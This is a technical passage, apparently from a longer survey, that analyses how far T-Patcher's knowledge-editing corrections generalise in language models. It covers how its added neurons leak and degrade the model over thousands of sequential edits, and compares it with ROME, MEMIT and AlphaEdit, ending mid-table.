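A T-Patcher correction usually carries over to a lightly reworded question, sometimes to a translation, and very rarely to a question that requires a step of reasoning from the corrected fact. Researchers often call this last kind of generalisation portability, which Jung and colleagues describe as applying the new knowledge in reasoning and other tasks rather than only memorising it as a direct answer.

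### Rewordings of the same question

In the original experiments, corrections carried over to 82% of paraphrases. On larger models, the figure has ranged from 22% to 97%. The table combines generality scores from Yao and colleagues with the December 2025 scores from Chen and colleagues. Yao and colleagues do not list scores for the unedited models.

| Model and test | zsRE: unedited | zsRE: after the edit | CounterFact: unedited | CounterFact: after the edit |
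| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T5-XL (Yao and colleagues) | – | 30.53 | – | 21.73 |
| GPT-J (Yao and colleagues) | – | 94.95 | – | 83.98 |
| GPT2-XL (Chen and colleagues) | 27.41 | 96.86 | 3.42 | 33.72 |
| GPT-J (Chen and colleagues) | 29.92 | 92.10 | 2.59 | 31.92 |
| Qwen3-1.7B (Chen and colleagues) | 34.99 | 90.40 | 2.76 | 25.29 |
| Qwen3-8B (Chen and colleagues) | 38.03 | 86.84 | 2.30 | 27.29 |

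Chen and colleagues give credit for each answer token that is among the model's five most likely predictions, so their zsRE scores are well above zero even before editing.

In their tests, corrections reached most zsRE paraphrases on all four models but no more than about a third of CounterFact's. The zsRE paraphrases come from back-translation, and Yao and colleagues point out that they often change only a few minor words. CounterFact's new answers are also harder to produce, because they are false statements to which the unedited model gives a very low probability. A paraphrase that activates a patch at half strength may be enough to produce an answer the model already ranked near the top, but not one it ranked much lower.

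In Yao and colleagues' tests, the gap between T-Patcher's success on edited prompts and on their paraphrases was widest for T5-XL on CounterFact, where it corrected 80.26% of the edited prompts but only 21.73% of the paraphrases. MEND, which changes T5-XL's own weights, corrected 93.40% of the same paraphrases, so an edit to this model can carry over to them. On zsRE, T-Patcher corrected almost the same share of T5-XL's paraphrases (30.53%) as of its edited prompts (30.52%), so its low paraphrase score there comes from edits that mostly failed even on the edited prompts.

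The 84% paraphrase score for GPT-J on CounterFact overstates how well the corrections generalize, because the same patches also changed about 92% of the answers to prompts about similar subjects. A patch that activates on almost any prompt of the right form will also activate on paraphrases.

### Other names for the subject

Most paraphrases keep the subject's name and reword the rest of the sentence, so Yao and colleagues built a test that replaces the name. They used aliases from Wikidata, or synonyms written by GPT-4 when Wikidata had no entry for the subject. For example, after an edit to "In what living being can PRDM16 be found?", they ask the model about "PR domain containing 16", which is the same gene.

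GPT-J answered 96.65% of these questions correctly after editing with T-Patcher, the best result of the seven editors tested, and 37.42% with ROME. The difference fits how the two methods recognise an edited fact. ROME relies on the hidden vector at the last token of the subject's name, which changes when the name does. T-Patcher uses the query at the position where the answer begins, after the model has processed the whole question, much of which is often unchanged.

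But the test has no control for patches that fire regardless of the subject. If the patch for the PRDM16 question also fired when the question was about an unrelated gene, the model would name the wrong organism there, but the alias score would be just as high. GPT-J's patches behaved very similarly on CounterFact's neighbouring prompts. So the 96.65% score shows that corrections still work when the subject's name changes, but it is weak evidence that the model connects the two names.

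### Other languages

Si and colleagues tested whether a correction made in English also works in other languages. They ran T-Patcher on a multilingual BERT with 10,496 FEVER claims, machine-translated into five other languages. The model already judged most of the claims correctly, which limited how much the overall scores could rise. A separate test used only the 722 claims that the unedited model got wrong in all six languages, so every score in the last column starts from zero.

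| Test language | All claims: unedited | All claims: after editing | The 722 claims: after editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English paraphrases | 84.86 | 90.34 | 66.26 |
| German | 85.32 | 90.42 | 57.62 |
| French | 85.92 | 91.54 | 64.96 |
| Spanish | 85.96 | 92.21 | 68.84 |
| Chinese | 82.73 | 83.02 | 5.96 |
| Arabic | 81.69 | 82.11 | 10.80 |

The corrections worked about as well on French and Spanish translations as on English paraphrases, but almost never worked on Chinese or Arabic translations. Some of the failures may come from bad translations, since nobody checked the translations by hand.

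Si and colleagues also used XNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in 15 languages, labeled by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Editing raised accuracy on the English examples from 81.66% to 99.66%. In the other 14 languages, average accuracy rose from 63.43% to 64.62%. Spanish gained the most, at 4.9 points, followed by French at 3.6 and German at 2.8.

Si and colleagues credit the reach across languages to the multilingual model rather than to the editor. The model represents sentences with the same meaning similarly, seemingly more so when the languages are related, so a patch trained in English can happen to fire on a Spanish translation. Sharing an alphabet with English doesn't explain which languages benefit most. Bulgarian and Russian, written in Cyrillic, gained 1.5 and 1.3 points, while Vietnamese, Turkish and Swahili, written in the Latin alphabet,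 gained only 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3.

### Reversed questions and one step of reasoning

Paraphrases, aliases and translations all keep the answer the same. Yao and colleagues also tested questions whose answers differ from the edited one but should still change because of the edit.

One group reverses the relation. If an edit changes Nebaioth's father from Ishmael to Babur, the answer to "Who is the son of Babur?" should become Nebaioth. The other group adds a reasoning step. If an edit changes Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to the University of Michigan, the model should say that he lived in Ann Arbor as a student, not in Dublin.

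| Editor on GPT-J | Reversed relation | One reasoning step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T-Patcher | 33.62 | 3.10 |
| Fine-tuning (layer 21) | 8.05 | 1.34 |
| ROME | 46.42 | 50.91 |
| MEMIT | 47.67 | 52.74 |
| IKE | 92.96 | 55.38 |

MEMIT is related to ROME and spreads its changes over several layers. IKE leaves the weights unchanged and puts the new fact into the prompt, along with examples of how to use it.

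T-Patcher did nearly as badly as fine-tuning on the reasoning questions, answering about one in 32 correctly. The main reason can't be that the model lacked the connecting facts, such as the University of Michigan being in Ann Arbor. Yao and colleagues used a connecting fact only if the unedited model, when asked about it, ranked the right answer among its ten most likely, and ROME got half of the questions right on the same model.

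### Chains of facts

MQuAKE and UniEdit contain harder questions. MQuAKE questions depend on chains of facts, and UniEdit questions may combine several changes, such as an alias, a reversed relation and extra reasoning steps. For instance, after an edit stating that the vaccine Kostaive prevents COVID-19, one prompt describes Kostaive as preventing a disease that can cause severe complications, and the model has to supply "respiratory failure".

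The next table gives generality scores from the December 2025 tests by Chen and colleagues.

| Model | MQuAKE: unedited | MQuAKE: T-Patcher | MQuAKE: ROME | MQuAKE: AlphaEdit | UniEdit: unedited | UniEdit: T-Patcher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT2-XL | 25.10 | 34.62 | 22.90 | 24.69 | 27.53 | 59.12 |
| GPT-J | 26.43 | 14.03 | 24.82 | 24.56 | 32.63 | 44.73 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 23.65 | 26.78 | 20.29 | 24.13 | 48.50 | 69.45 |
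| Qwen3-8B | 25.01 | 25.27 | 23.90 | 23.51 | 45.70 | 49.18 |

Editing with T-Patcher raised Qwen3-8B's MQuAKE score by only a quarter of a point, to 25.27, and reduced GPT-J's by nearly half. The edits themselves had mostly worked, with reliability of 86% and 89%.

ROME and AlphaEdit share this weakness and scored below the unedited model in seven of their eight MQuAKE tests. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar results for single edits. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit had reliability between 0.66 and 0.86, but portability between 0.09 and 0.17, so ROME's 50.91 in the 2023 test seems to depend on easier questions.

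Plain fine-tuning did much better on MQuAKE, scoring 62.77 on GPT-J and between 32 and 44 on the other models. The fine-tuned models may have achieved this without reasoning with the new facts, and an experiment by He, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* helps to explain how. They took two-step questions from MQuAKE, such as "Which country is the tallest building in the world located in?", and edited one of the two facts behind each answer.

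For the question "Which country is the tallest building in?", an edit that moves the Burj Khalifa to Spain changes the correct answer to Spain. A model that outputs "Spain" whenever a prompt resembles the edit gets this right without any reasoning. But if the edit makes the Eiffel Tower the tallest building, the correct answer is France, and a model that repeats its new answer outputs "Eiffel Tower".

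He and colleagues measured how often this second kind of error happens with ROME on GPT-J. With ROME's usual layer, the edited model gave the right final answer in 85 cases, and in 121 when they barred it from giving the edit's own new answer. Barring that answer made little difference to the unedited model, which was right in 121 cases without the restriction and 125 with it.

T-Patcher may have the same problem, which would explain why GPT-J scored below its unedited level. A patch that fires on a two-step question makes the answer it was trained to give more likely, which can push the correct tokens out of the top five. But Chen and colleagues don't report separate scores for edits to the first and last facts in a chain, so their results can't confirm this.

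T-Patcher improved all four models' generality on UniEdit, by between 3.5 points on Qwen3-8B and almost 32 on GPT2-XL. These averages mix paraphrases with reasoning questions, and Chen and colleagues found in their original UniEdit tests that most editors score lower as a question combines more kinds of change. In those tests, T-Patcher raised GPT2-XL from 28.04 to 45.40 and GPT-J from 33.04 to 48.16, but lowered Llama-3.1 8B from 51.81 to 49.83. T-Patcher thus helped the two 8-billion-weight models least. Size might not be the cause, since the larger models in the December tests also ran at lower numerical precision. Qwen3-8B can answer many of UniEdit's questions after an edit, since it scored 64.85 with ROME.

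### Why the reach is narrow

T-Patcher has no training loss for making a patch activate on paraphrases, so a paraphrase gets the correction only if its query happens to be close enough to the mistake's query. This follows from the formulas, and the experiments on training support it.

Patches trained without the memory losses worked on more paraphrases, and patches worked on Chinese translations once Si and colleagues included translations in the training. The same kind of neuron in the same layer can therefore handle a distant rewording if training includes it.

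It is less clear how close the queries for different phrasings are to each other. In a similar measurement for ROME on GPT-J, He and colleagues compared the vectors at the subject's name in the original and reworded prompts. Average similarity fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to about 0.50 at layer 25. This seems to contradict the layer test by Huang and colleagues, in which patches nearer the output generalised better.

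The two results may be compatible, because the vectors come from different positions in the text. The GPT-J vectors come from the subject's name, which usually appears before the end of the prompt. The upper layers at that position predict the word after the name, which can differ between phrasings. A patch takes its input from the position where the answer begins, and the next word there should be the same for both phrasings. Similarity at that position could therefore increase towards the top of the model, but neither group measured it.

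#### A patch pushes towards one answer

Narrow firing is only part of the problem with reasoning questions, because a patch that does fire on one still pushes towards the wrong answer. Suppose someone asks in which city Watts Humphrey lived as a student. The unedited model gives "Dublin" a score of 3.0, "Ann" (the start of "Ann Arbor") 1.0, and "University" (the start of "University of Michigan") −1.0. For each unit of activation, the patch adds 2 to "University". It also adds 0.2 to "Ann", because the two tokens have slightly similar rows in the output matrix. Leaving out normalisation, the scores are:

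| Activation | Dublin | Ann | University | The answer begins with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | Dublin |
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | Dublin |
| 3 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 5.0 | University |

The right answer, "Ann", never has the highest score, whatever the patch's activation. It would overtake "Dublin" only at an activation above 10, where "University" would score above 19. The patch has a single value vector, so changing the activation changes only how far each score moves, not its direction.

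The same argument applies to reversed questions, since a patch that has learned to produce "Babur" has no good way to produce "Nebaioth". T-Patcher's 33.62% on reversed questions is therefore puzzling. GPT-J may have given some of those answers before the edit, but Yao and colleagues don't report a score for the unedited model, and MEND scored zero on the same questions.

#### The correction comes too late

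ROME also trains each edit towards a single answer, yet it got half of Yao and colleagues' reasoning questions right. It probably does better because the layers above its edit can retrieve further facts about the new answer, while T-Patcher's patches have no layers above them to do this.

*Hopping Too Late* (2024) traced two-step questions through several language models and found that the final answer has usually formed by the middle-to-upper layers. The layers above that mainly raise the score of the chosen token. By the time a last-layer patch activates, the model has already carried out the second step with the old fact.

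He et al. tested the effect of depth by applying ROME at different layers of the 28-layer GPT-J. In the table, "reworded" is accuracy on a rephrased question about the edited fact alone.

| Edited layer | First fact edited: reworded | First fact edited: two-step | Second fact edited: reworded | Second fact edited: two-step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 92.5 | 28.3 | 79.7 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 89.6 | 22.5 | 72.1 | 6.7 |
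| 15 | 72.5 | 14.2 | 52.6 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 31.7 | 3.3 | 28.1 | 10.0 |

When the first fact is edited, two-step accuracy falls from 28.3% to 3.3% as the edit moves to later layers. Part of this drop is unrelated to reasoning, because edits in later layers also fail on most rewordings. But the two-step score divided by the reworded score still falls from about 31% to 10%. When the second fact is edited, two-step accuracy rises in later layers, even though accuracy on rewordings drops sharply. This pattern is expected if an edit has to take effect before the model uses the fact.

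Yao and colleagues' examples of reasoning questions all put the edited fact first, where an edit to a late layer does the most harm. Among the other methods they scored, fine-tuning at layer 21 answered 1.34% of these questions correctly, and MEMIT, which edited layers 3 to 8, answered 52.74%. These scores fit the same pattern, but the methods differ in much more than depth, so the comparison is only suggestive.

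T-Patcher's design guarantees that, within a single prediction, no later layer can use what a patch adds. The inference that this explains most of T-Patcher's 3.10% is well supported, but the supporting experiment used ROME and stopped at layer 20. Huang and colleagues moved patches between layers but measured generality only on paraphrases. A direct test would repeat their experiment with two-step questions.

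A model could also get around the problem by writing out the patched fact first, because it reads each token it has written before it writes the next. If it first wrote "Watts Humphrey attended the University of Michigan", with the patch supplying the university, it could then look up the city in the ordinary way. In their tests, He and colleagues deliberately prevented this by using prompts that encouraged GPT-J to answer directly. Many current models do write out their reasoning, so they might make better use of a patch than the 2023 scores suggest. But the patch would have to fire on the model's own wording of the fact, so the problem of rewordings would remain.

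### When a narrow fix is enough

Huang and colleagues required only that the edited model give the right answer on equivalent inputs, meaning those with the same right answer as the edited one. They never promised that a correction would spread to related facts. The question about Humphrey's city is not equivalent, because its answer is Ann Arbor rather than the University of Michigan. By this standard, most of the hardest tests above measure something T-Patcher wasn't built to do.

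Read literally, however, that definition covers every claim with the same label, which is far more than a T-Patcher correction reaches. Training even discourages the patch from reaching that far, because the memory set is a random sample that includes many claims with the same label as the edited one, and the memory losses train the patch to stay inactive on them.

A narrow fix is often the right one. When Facebook's software translated "good morning" as "attack them", the company needed it to translate that phrase and its close variants correctly. No other fact depended on the translation, so a broader edit would only have risked damaging the translation of other phrases. Huang and colleagues defend slight overfitting to the edited examples because these come from real use and reflect what users ask.

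T-Patcher's longest runs suggest that the reach of its corrections has some practical value. The unedited BERT made 1,231 mistakes on the full set of claims, while T-Patcher needed 998 edits over the same set. For question answering, the unedited BART made 2,766 mistakes, while T-Patcher needed 2,308 edits. Earlier patches therefore prevented more errors than they caused, and the prevented errors were presumably on inputs similar to those already corrected.

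The defence is much weaker for facts that other answers depend on. After a patch that replaces Rishi Sunak with Keir Starmer as prime minister, a model may name Starmer correctly but still give Sunak's wife as the prime minister's spouse. A user who sees both answers has reason to distrust the model. To fix the second answer with T-Patcher, an engineer has to notice the error and train another patch.

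## What happens as patches accumulate, and what do they cost?

T-Patcher never deletes a patch, so a model that receives thousands of corrections carries thousands of extra neurons. In the original experiments, the added neurons did almost no harm in fact-checking but reduced the question-answering model's accuracy. The results were much worse in later tests on larger models.

### The original long runs

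Besides the short streams, Huang and colleagues ran each full edit set as a single stream. The unedited models made 1,231 mistakes on the claims and 2,766 on the questions.

| Editor | Edits made | Edits kept | Training accuracy kept | Test accuracy kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Fact-checking (FEVER)** | | | | |
| T-Patcher | 998 | 1.00 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Fine-tuning, all layers, KL | 1,250 | 0.16 | 0.998 | 1.002 |
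| SERA | 1,588 | 1.00 | 0.717 | 0.709 |
| **Question answering (zsRE)** | | | | |
| T-Patcher | 2,308 | 0.97 | 0.912 | 0.948 |
| Fine-tuning, all layers, KL | 2,821 | 0.14 | 0.936 | 0.974 |
| SERA | 3,558 | 0.97 | 0.728 | 0.694 |

In question answering, T-Patcher's accuracy fell from 56.6% to about 51.6% on the training sample and from 23.1% to about 21.9% on the test questions. Fine-tuning preserved slightly more accuracy, but it lost 86% of its corrections.

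The unedited model made 2,766 errors. T-Patcher needed 458 fewer edits than that, because its patches prevented more errors on later questions than they caused. Fine-tuning and SERA caused more errors than they prevented, so they needed 55 and 792 more edits than the 2,766 baseline, respectively.

T-Patcher prevented errors in the stream but still lost test accuracy. Huang and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the edit questions differ from the test questions, on which the unedited model did much worse, so fixing errors on one set doesn't necessarily help on the other. The other is that the patched model slightly overfits the edited examples.

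The difference between the sets can explain why test accuracy didn't rise, but not why it fell, or why accuracy fell more on the training sample, which comes from the same original data as the edit set. Some patches must have changed answers that were right before. Timing may explain part of the contrast with the stream. When a question arrived in the stream, the model had on average only about half of its eventual patches, while the accuracy tests were run after all of them had been added.

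The relative loss of accuracy grew roughly in proportion to the number of edits. The long question-answering stream had about 17 times as many edits as a short one, and its loss was about 29 times as large on training questions and 13 times as large on test questions.

### How small leaks add up

The patches shift the layer's output by the sum of their terms $a_i \cdot v_i$. Every activation $a_i$ should be zero on an unrelated question, but in question answering the average size was 0.10. That is small compared with the 6.78 a patch reaches on the mistake it was added to fix, but the long run ended with about 4,070 patches. If all the $v_i$ pointed the same way, these small activations would add up to about 60 times the strength of a single correction.

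Values that point in unrelated directions mostly cancel, so the length of their sum grows with the square root of the number of patches. This gives a rough estimate of the combined leak, assuming all values have the same length and the measured averages also hold in the long runs.

| Run | Patches | Average leak | Combined leak | Activation on own mistake | Training accuracy kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
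| Fact-checking, long | 998 | 0.05 | 1.6 | 10.25 | 0.999 |
| Question answering, short | about 250 | 0.10 | 1.6 | 6.78 | 0.997 |
| Question answering, long | about 4,070 | 0.10 | 6.4 | 6.78 | 0.912 |

By this estimate, the leaks in the long question-answering run are together about as strong as one patch firing fully on every question. The combined leaks are much weaker in the two runs with little damage. Leaks are also less likely to cause errors in fact-checking, because the model makes one choice between two labels, whereas in question answering a single wrong token makes the whole answer wrong.

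The leaks may cancel less well than this. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the right answer to an unrelated question leads the runner-up by 1.5 points. Each patch has an activation of −0.05 there, and its value moves the gap by 0.5 per unit of activation, so one leak moves the gap by 0.025. Leaving out normalisation, the typical total shift is:

| Patches | Directions are random | 55% of patches push the same way |
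| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| 4,000 | 1.6 | 10 |

If the patches' leaks push in random directions, the model usually keeps the right answer with 1,000 patches but may not with 4,000. If there is a slight imbalance against the right answer, 1,000 patches are enough to change it. An imbalance could easily arise when many corrections share a first token, because their values all favour that token and their leaks shift its score together.

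T-Patcher's training doesn't limit this total, because the memory losses apply only to the patches in the current edit. Patches that each look harmless can therefore add up to a harmful total. Using ReLU for the patches should remove most of the leakage.

### Longer streams on larger models

In 2023, Yao and colleagues ran sequential edits on larger models and described methods that freeze the original weights, including T-Patcher, as generally stable. ROME performed well through 10 edits but had degraded by the 100th, and MEND's performance had dropped sharply by the 10th.

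Pan and colleagues found a moderate decline when they corrected MiniGPT-4's answers to questions about images. They scored generality separately for reworded questions and for changed images.

| Edits | Reliability | Generality, text | Generality, images | Locality, text | Locality, images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 83.0 | 68.2 | 66.0 | 84.8 | 82.0 |
| 10 | 79.2 | 62.5 | 61.4 | 83.4 | 79.5 |
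| 20 | 76.6 | 56.6 | 54.8 | 81.5 | 78.2 |

Generality fell by more than 11 points and locality by less than 4. The corrected answer usually leads by a smaller margin on reworded questions, so small shifts from other patches can overturn it more easily. MEND's reliability fell about twice as far as T-Patcher's, from 98.8 to 85.1, but was still higher after 20 edits.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested T-Patcher on much longer streams, with up to 10,000 edits, in *Lifelong Knowledge Editing for LLMs with Retrieval-Augmented Continuous Prompt Learning*. The paper introduces an editor called RECIPE. Its reliability measure covers every edit made so far, so it resembles "edits kept". The table gives the zsRE results.

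| Edits | Llama-2 7B: reliability | Llama-2 7B: locality | GPT-J: reliability | GPT-J: locality | GPT2-XL: reliability | GPT2-XL: locality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 86.35 | 86.34 | 94.66 | 90.92 | 39.41 | 97.49 |
| 10 | 57.33 | 36.68 | 85.20 | 77.19 | 47.57 | 90.34 |
| 100 | 46.05 | 9.67 | 68.52 | 52.77 | 51.98 | 78.48 |
| 1,000 | 44.72 | 4.38 | 45.71 | 10.53 | 45.97 | 60.46 |
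| 10,000 | 37.53 | 3.94 | 31.40 | 3.79 | 36.60 | 17.51 |

After 1,000 edits, Llama-2 gave its original answer to only about 4% of the unrelated questions. Its reliability, averaged over three datasets, was about 51%, compared with 27% for the unedited model, so the patches still corrected some mistakes. On CounterFact, locality after 1,000 edits was below 12% on all three models.

The model also got worse at general tasks. Chen and colleagues gave Llama-2 four general tests after 1,000 edits. Its score fell from 41.54 to 22.84 on MMLU, an exam with four options per question, and from 38.91 to 19.62 on a common-sense test with five. Both final scores are close to chance. On a reading test, its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from about 3 to about 100. Fine-tuning and ROME did similar damage, so freezing the original weights gave T-Patcher no visible advantage here.

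These results are hard to reconcile with the original long runs, where 998 patches left BERT's accuracy intact. One difference is that many patches in the RECIPE tests worked poorly even as single edits. A single CounterFact edit to GPT-J changed 86% of the answers to unrelated prompts. On GPT2-XL, single zsRE edits were only 39% reliable.

An editing method can score well on single edits and still damage the model over many. If every edit changed a separate random 1% of answers, only about 37% would be unchanged after 100 edits. To keep 95% unchanged after 1,000 edits, each edit could change only about one answer in 20,000. In practice the damage overlaps, so locality falls more slowly. GPT-J kept 77% of its answers after ten zsRE edits, whereas it would have kept 39% if each edit had done independent damage at the single-edit rate. But a locality test with a few hundred prompts is too small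 to distinguish an edit that changes one answer in 20,000 from one that changes one in 2,000.

Locality on zsRE fell fastest on Llama-2, which has gated layers. If the patches reused the layer's SiLU function, each would leak more than a GELU patch. T-Patcher's initialisation of values may also matter. Every entry of a new value starts out positive, so the values of all patches share a direction. BERT, BART and the two GPT models remove this shared part when they subtract the average entry during normalisation. Llama models don't subtract the average, so leaks along the shared direction could build up in Llama-2. Chen and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

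Chen and colleagues also used UniEdit to test sequential edits. They report that performance generally declined as edits accumulated, most severely for ROME. The most robust editors were SERAC and GRACE, which both look up stored corrections when an input arrives.

### Do added neurons take over and slow the model down?

Chen and colleagues argue that adding neurons without limit lets them progressively dominate the model's inference, which reduces both its speed and its ability.

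Their own timings show only a slight loss of speed. After 10,000 edits, inference took 0.0615 seconds with T-Patcher, about 4% longer than the 0.0589 seconds with fine-tuning, which adds nothing to the model. Such a small slowdown is plausible, since 10,000 patches add only about 1.2% to the weights of a 7-billion-weight model. GRACE took 0.0936 seconds, so looking up corrections can take far more time than computing thousands of extra neurons.

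Models do lose ability in the RECIPE tests, but the number of added neurons alone doesn't explain the loss. On Llama-2, ten edits were enough to change most of the answers to unrelated zsRE questions, while BERT had almost no loss with 998 patches. How often and how strongly each patch fires on other inputs seems to matter more than the number of patches. The RECIPE tests can't separate these effects because they don't vary the quality of the patches while holding their number fixed.

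### How long an edit takes

An edit took Huang and colleagues 7.1 seconds in fact-checking and 18.9 seconds in question answering on one V100, a data-centre GPU released in 2017. These times fell to 4.7 and 12.4 seconds when they used 10,000 memory examples instead of 40,000. With 40,000, the two long runs would take about 2 and 12 hours of editing.

Larger models take much longer. Yao and colleagues timed ten edits to GPT-J on two V100s:

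| Editor | Ten CounterFact edits (seconds) | Ten zsRE edits (seconds) | Preparation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T-Patcher | 1,864.74 | 1,825.15 | none |
| ROME | 147.2 | 183.0 | hours to days |
| Fine-tuning (one layer) | 35.94 | 58.86 | none |
| SERAC | 5.31 | 6.51 | over 36 hours |
| MEND | 0.51 | 0.52 | over 7 hours |

T-Patcher was the slowest of the editors timed, at about three minutes per edit, because it trains new neurons from scratch for every mistake. MEND needed about 0.05 seconds per edit, but only after seven hours of training. T-Patcher could make about 135 edits in that time, so it would finish a shorter list of corrections first. MEND would finish a longer list first, but its speed is of little use if the edits come one after another, because its performance then declines quickly.

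Chen and colleagues report 5.9 seconds per T-Patcher edit, about a thirtieth of the GPT-J figure, but they don't say which of their three models they timed. Newer GPUs and fewer training steps could explain much of the difference.

Three minutes per edit is acceptable if a person has to find and check the right answer anyway, but at the GPT-J rate, 2,308 edits would take five days.

### Replacing and removing patches

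A patch can become outdated. Suppose an engineer patched a model in 2023 to name Rishi Sunak as the UK's prime minister, and Keir Starmer has since replaced him. T-Patcher would treat "Sunak" as a new mistake and train a second patch while keeping the first one frozen. Both patches then fire on the question, and the second must outweigh both the first patch and the model's original answer.

This can work on the edited question but fail on a rewording. If the rewording activates the old patch strongly and the new one only weakly, the model answers "Sunak" again. Two corrections that are both still valid can conflict in the same way, for instance if the patches for two countries' prime ministers activate on each other's questions. At the end of the long question-answering run, the model got about 70 of its 2,308 edited questions wrong. Perhaps 20 of those edits had failed from the start, so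 later patches probably undid most of the others.

Replacement also creates a problem in training. The memory set gains queries from earlier edits, and the same question always produces the same query at the last layer. The set may therefore contain the very query on which the new patch has to fire. With the original loss weights and $z$ as the patch's pre-activation on that query, the activation loss and the first memory loss contribute about

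$$e^{-z} + 0.2\,e^{z},$$

which is lowest at a $z$ of only 0.8. The edit loss can still push the activation higher, but the memory loss works against it. An engineer should therefore delete the old query from the memory set before training the replacement.

Removing the outdated patch first is cleaner. Deleting it subtracts its term $a_p \cdot v_p$ from the layer's output and leaves the layer's other activations unchanged, because patches in the same layer don't feed into one another. Fine-tuning has no comparable way to undo a single edit. The engineer needs a record of which patches belong to which correction, because correcting one answer may take up to five patches.

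Removing a patch can still bring back other errors. The patch may have corrected later questions that the model would otherwise have got wrong, and those questions have no patches of their own. Patches trained while the old one was present may also rely slightly on its leaks. Huang and colleagues didn't test removing individual patches, so how often this happens is unknown. Rerunning all the corrected questions after each deletion is a sensible precaution.

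### Fine-tuning on the accumulated mistakes

Huang and colleagues suggest using T-Patcher to fix each mistake promptly, then fine-tuning the original model on all the accumulated mistakes and removing the patches. Removing them returns the model to its original size and eliminates any leaks they caused.

They didn't test this advice, and neither did Yao and colleagues, Pan and colleagues, or the RECIPE and UniEdit papers. Sequential fine-tuning gave poor results, but fine-tuning on all the mistakes together might not, because the model sees every correction throughout training. It could still damage unrelated answers or fail on rewordings of the corrected inputs. A proper test would compare the patched and the fine-tuned model on the corrected inputs, their paraphrases and a broad sample of other tasks before anyone deletes the patches.

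The best time to fine-tune would depend on the model and the task. BERT lost almost no accuracy after 998 edits, while BART appears to have lost about 1% of its accuracy on training questions after a few hundred. An engineer could track accuracy on a fixed set of unrelated questions and fine-tune once it drops by a chosen amount.

If fine-tuning changes any layer below the patches, the engineer would have to discard every old patch at once, including those whose corrections the fine-tuned model failed to learn. The same text would now produce a different query at the last layer, so the old keys may no longer match the mistakes they were added to correct. The stored queries in the memory set would also be out of date, so the engineer would have to compute a new set before patching the remaining errors.

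## How do rival editing methods compare?

Editing methods differ in what triggers a correction, where they store it and what else it can affect. T-Patcher stores each correction in new neurons, which apply it whenever they fire, even on the wrong inputs. Rival methods either change the model's existing weights, sometimes using a second network, or store corrections in a memory outside the model.

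### Rewriting the weights

Fine-tuning is the simplest way to rewrite weights. A feed-forward layer outputs $a \cdot V + b_v$, where $a$ is the row of neuron activations and $V$ holds the neurons' values. If $a_e$ is the row of activations at the mistake, one training step on that token changes $V$ by

$$\Delta = -\eta\, a_e^{\top} g,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output and $\eta$ is the learning rate. For any other input with activations $a$, the layer's output moves by $-\eta\,(a \cdot a_e)\,g$. This is much like adding a neuron with key $a_e$ and value $-\eta g$, except that nothing can switch it off. The fine-tuned layer changes its output for every input whose activations aren't exactly perpendicular to $a_e$.

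ROME also changes $V$, but it calculates the change from a formula:

1. Choose a layer. Meng and colleagues added noise to the prompt, restored the hidden vectors in part of the model, and looked for the layers that brought back the right answer.
2. Record the activations $a_e$ in that layer at the last token of the subject's name.
3. Search for an output vector $v^*$ that makes the model give the new answer when it replaces the layer's output at that position.
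4. Change $V$ so that $a_e$ produces $v^*$, with as little effect as possible on the layer's output for a large sample of ordinary text.

The first step is less precise than it sounds, because Meng and colleagues restored ten consecutive layers at once and credited the effect to the middle one (Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues, 2026, *LOKI*).

MEMIT handles many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. It also relaxes the fourth step, trading an exact match on the edit against the effect on other text. Leaving out the bias, the change for a single edit minimises

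$$\big|a_e \cdot (V + \Delta) - v^*\big|^2 + \lambda \sum_i \big|a_i \cdot \Delta\big|^2,$$

where the $a_i$ are the activations for the sample text and $\lambda$ sets how strongly to protect them. Write $r = v^* - a_e \cdot V$ for the shift that the edit needs, and $C = \sum_i a_i^{\top} a_i$. The solution shifts the output for any activations $a$ by

$$a \cdot \Delta = s(a)\, r, \qquad s(a) = \frac{a\, C^{-1} a_e^{\top}}{\lambda + a_e\, C^{-1} a_e^{\top}}.$$

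The number $s(a)$ is the share of the full correction that an input receives. With $\lambda = 0$, the edited input's share is 1, as in ROME. A larger $\lambda$ reduces this share by an amount that depends on the edit. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that an edit gets a small share if its activations lie in directions in which ordinary text also produces large activations. In a test of 10,000 CounterFact edits with $\lambda = 15{,}000$, many edits to Llama-3 8B failed because $\lambda$ was too high, while GPT-J's unrelated answers got worse because it was too low.

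The formula also requires $C$ to have an inverse. Yao and colleagues found that it doesn't have one on OPT-13B, a 13-billion-weight model from Meta. ROME's reliability on zsRE was 22% on that model, compared with 99% on the larger GPT-NeoX-20B.

AlphaEdit protects ordinary text more strictly. It finds the directions that the sample activations hardly use, called their null space, and restricts the edit to those directions. If $P$ is the matrix that removes everything else from a vector, the share becomes

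$$s(a) = \frac{a\, P\, a_e^{\top}}{\mu + a_e\, P\, a_e^{\top}},$$

where $\mu$ limits the size of the change. Activations with no part in the null space have $aP = 0$, so their output doesn't move at all. In practice the sample text may use every direction a little, and AlphaEdit treats the least-used ones as unused, so the protection is approximate. It also penalises changes to the outputs for earlier edits.

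To compare these rules, suppose the two-number query vectors from the earlier example enter each kind of editor, and the only protected sample is (2, 1). The plain update is the formula above with $C$ equal to the identity matrix and $\lambda = 0$, and the null-space update has $\mu = 0$. The table shows the share of the full correction that each vector receives.

| Vector | Plain update | Null-space update | Trained patch |
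| --- | --- | --- | --- |
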